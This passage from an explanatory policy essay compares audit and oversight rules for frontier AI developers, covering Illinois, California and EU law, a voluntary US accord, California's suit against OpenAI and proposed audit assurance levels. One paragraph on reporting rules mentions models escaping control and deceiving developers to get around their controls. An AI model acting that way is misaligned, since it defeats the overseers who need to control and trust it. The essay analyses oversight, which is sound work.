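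OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted a rule that also binds their competitors, which is a good reason for a careful company to support regulation. Their support suggests that they did not expect the audits to be much of a burden.

### California's optional verifiers and registered auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Under the first, SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish the criteria. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

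These organizations could judge the danger itself, which the Illinois audit does not require. The developer may pay them market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result, and they must not rely on the developer for their operations or management. The state can suspend or terminate an organization's designation over a conflict of interest.

A developer's main legal incentive to hire an outside auditor would come from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the recognized standards, though the audit does not settle the case. But the act does not require the developer to publish the audit, so it could keep an unfavorable result private. Each auditing organization must send the state a yearly report on its own methods and funding, not on the models it has assessed.

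The second law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits from January 2029 without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text, which has the most detailed independence rules of any of these laws:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count.
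- It may not audit a system or process that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- It may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over.

An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final version lets them accept one the day after they finish. An auditor hoping for such a job would have a reason to be lenient, even without discussing the job with the client.

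Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following the standards of their own profession. Those standards are much more developed than any in AI auditing, but Arthur Andersen's staff were also licensed accountants bound by professional rules on independence.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives the client a report, which must describe anything the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in its access. This requirement is useful, but SB 53 does not require an audit, so the registry may at first have little effect on how frontier developers judge their models.

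Both laws could still make it easier to require audits later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

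Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes its own framework and, as in California, makes the first decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched in good time and found nobody suitable. The developer chooses the evaluators and sends its report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The exception for unsuccessful searches is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to search hard.

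Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act against these developers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can call on a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

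For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. A fine that large could change the decision of a company that would lose $1 billion from a halt, if the company thinks the Commission is likely to discover the problem. Unlike the developer, the Commission does not profit from the model, though companies and governments may put political pressure on it.

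These powers concern a model's presence on the European market, so they are much less suited to stopping a training run in California or a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. The Commission can appoint its own experts after a release, but the developer does not need the Commission's sign-off beforehand.

| Rules | Who chooses and pays the outsider | Test of independence | What the outsider judges | Who sees the report | Power to order a halt |
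|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No audit required | None set | Nothing | The public sees the developer's own summaries | None in the act; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | No annual audit required | None known | Nothing | The developer publishes its own disclosures | None known |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest either way; fee not tied to the result | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | The developer; the state and the public after redaction | None in the act; the attorney general can seek fines |
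| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | No operational or management dependence; fee not tied to the result | Risks of the system | No duty to publish | None |
| California, AB 1405 | Left to other laws or the client | No relationship likely to impair judgment; limits on moving between jobs | Controls needed to comply with state law | The client | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Independent and qualified | Dangers of the model | The AI Office, through the developer's report | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

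The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings could abandon the accord and risk only embarrassment, although embarrassment may do real harm to a company that has just sold shares to the public.

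### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents in which it says the company lost control of its models. No court has ruled on the claims, so the suit is not evidence that OpenAI broke the law. The suit shows how enforcement differs from an audit, because the state acted after the incidents.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the penalty section provides only for fines (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). An order to stop using or releasing a model would probably have to be based on a different law.

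If the lawsuit goes ahead, however, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal records and have its staff testify under oath, which no current reviewer of the company can do. OpenAI could not limit the state to a list of approved employees. The evidence might show how the company reached its determinations, though a settlement could keep much of it private.

Enforcement after the fact also works best for failures that leave traces, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model does not meet a safety trigger, the state may have nothing to investigate.

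Even a serious escape may fall outside the reporting rules. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. To know whether it must report a deception, the developer therefore has to judge how dangerous its own model is. Illinois uses the same definitions but requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

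### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing these companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, and its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would probably gain work or access if governments adopted the proposal, but they also know better than most what outsiders can currently verify.

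The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, internal use of models and safety decisions. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The last comparison matters because it would let auditors criticize a developer that fully complied with its own weak framework.

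Readers also need to know how much an auditor took on trust. The proposal therefore grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more access to confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of risk across the company.
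- **Level 3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted. Neither the technology nor the organizations needed for it exist yet.
- **Level 4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is also not yet possible.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitored every internal use of a model. In a basic audit, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and interview the person in charge. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would compare the monitoring records with the computing records to look for gaps. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that nobody had altered either set of records.

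*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. SB 315 sets no level and instead refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The field has few accepted standards, so two audits under the Illinois law could reach the same favorable conclusion after very different amounts of work.

Under the proposal, auditors would also define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company had selected. They would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, which would expire when those assumptions no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model. An Illinois report has no expiry date, but a new one is required each year.

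### Too few auditors, checklists, delay and capture

Business groups objected that laws on AI audits were premature. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce testified that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without such standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. She was right that standards are thin, but auditors develop them partly by doing audits, and delaying the laws until standards mature would leave developers judging themselves.

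The shortage of auditors is less serious for the Illinois audit than for more ambitious schemes. METR found only twelve published frameworks in 2025, so even if the act covered every company that published one, Illinois would require about a dozen audits a year. A large accounting firm could hire or contract with the necessary experts, as the act allows. It would be much harder to find enough people to test every important model for every danger, and strict independence rules would shrink the supply further.

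A compliance audit can also turn into a checklist. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this among its most urgent concerns. Boeing, for example, followed the established process for delegated certification and still produced a dangerous aircraft. Illinois's requirement to assess internal controls and recommend improvements lets an auditor go beyond the checklist, but an auditor that wants to be hired again may choose not to.

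None of the audits described here makes developers wait for an auditor's approval, so the strong objection that waiting would cause delay doesn't apply to them. The American laws avoid delay, but as a result the findings will often come too late. A developer could get earlier findings without waiting for months if auditors examined slow-changing matters, such as its governance, between releases, leaving only a shorter check of the new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar mix of periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring.

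Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees, is the hardest objection to answer while developers hire their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on clients. With such a body in place, auditors would have to worry about losing accreditation as well as clients, but companies could try to influence the body too. SB 813 requires the working groups that help identify California's standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These engineers have knowledge the state needs, but they also have an interest in standards their employers can easily meet.

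By January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor a report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. The agency will have at most one year of audits to learn from.
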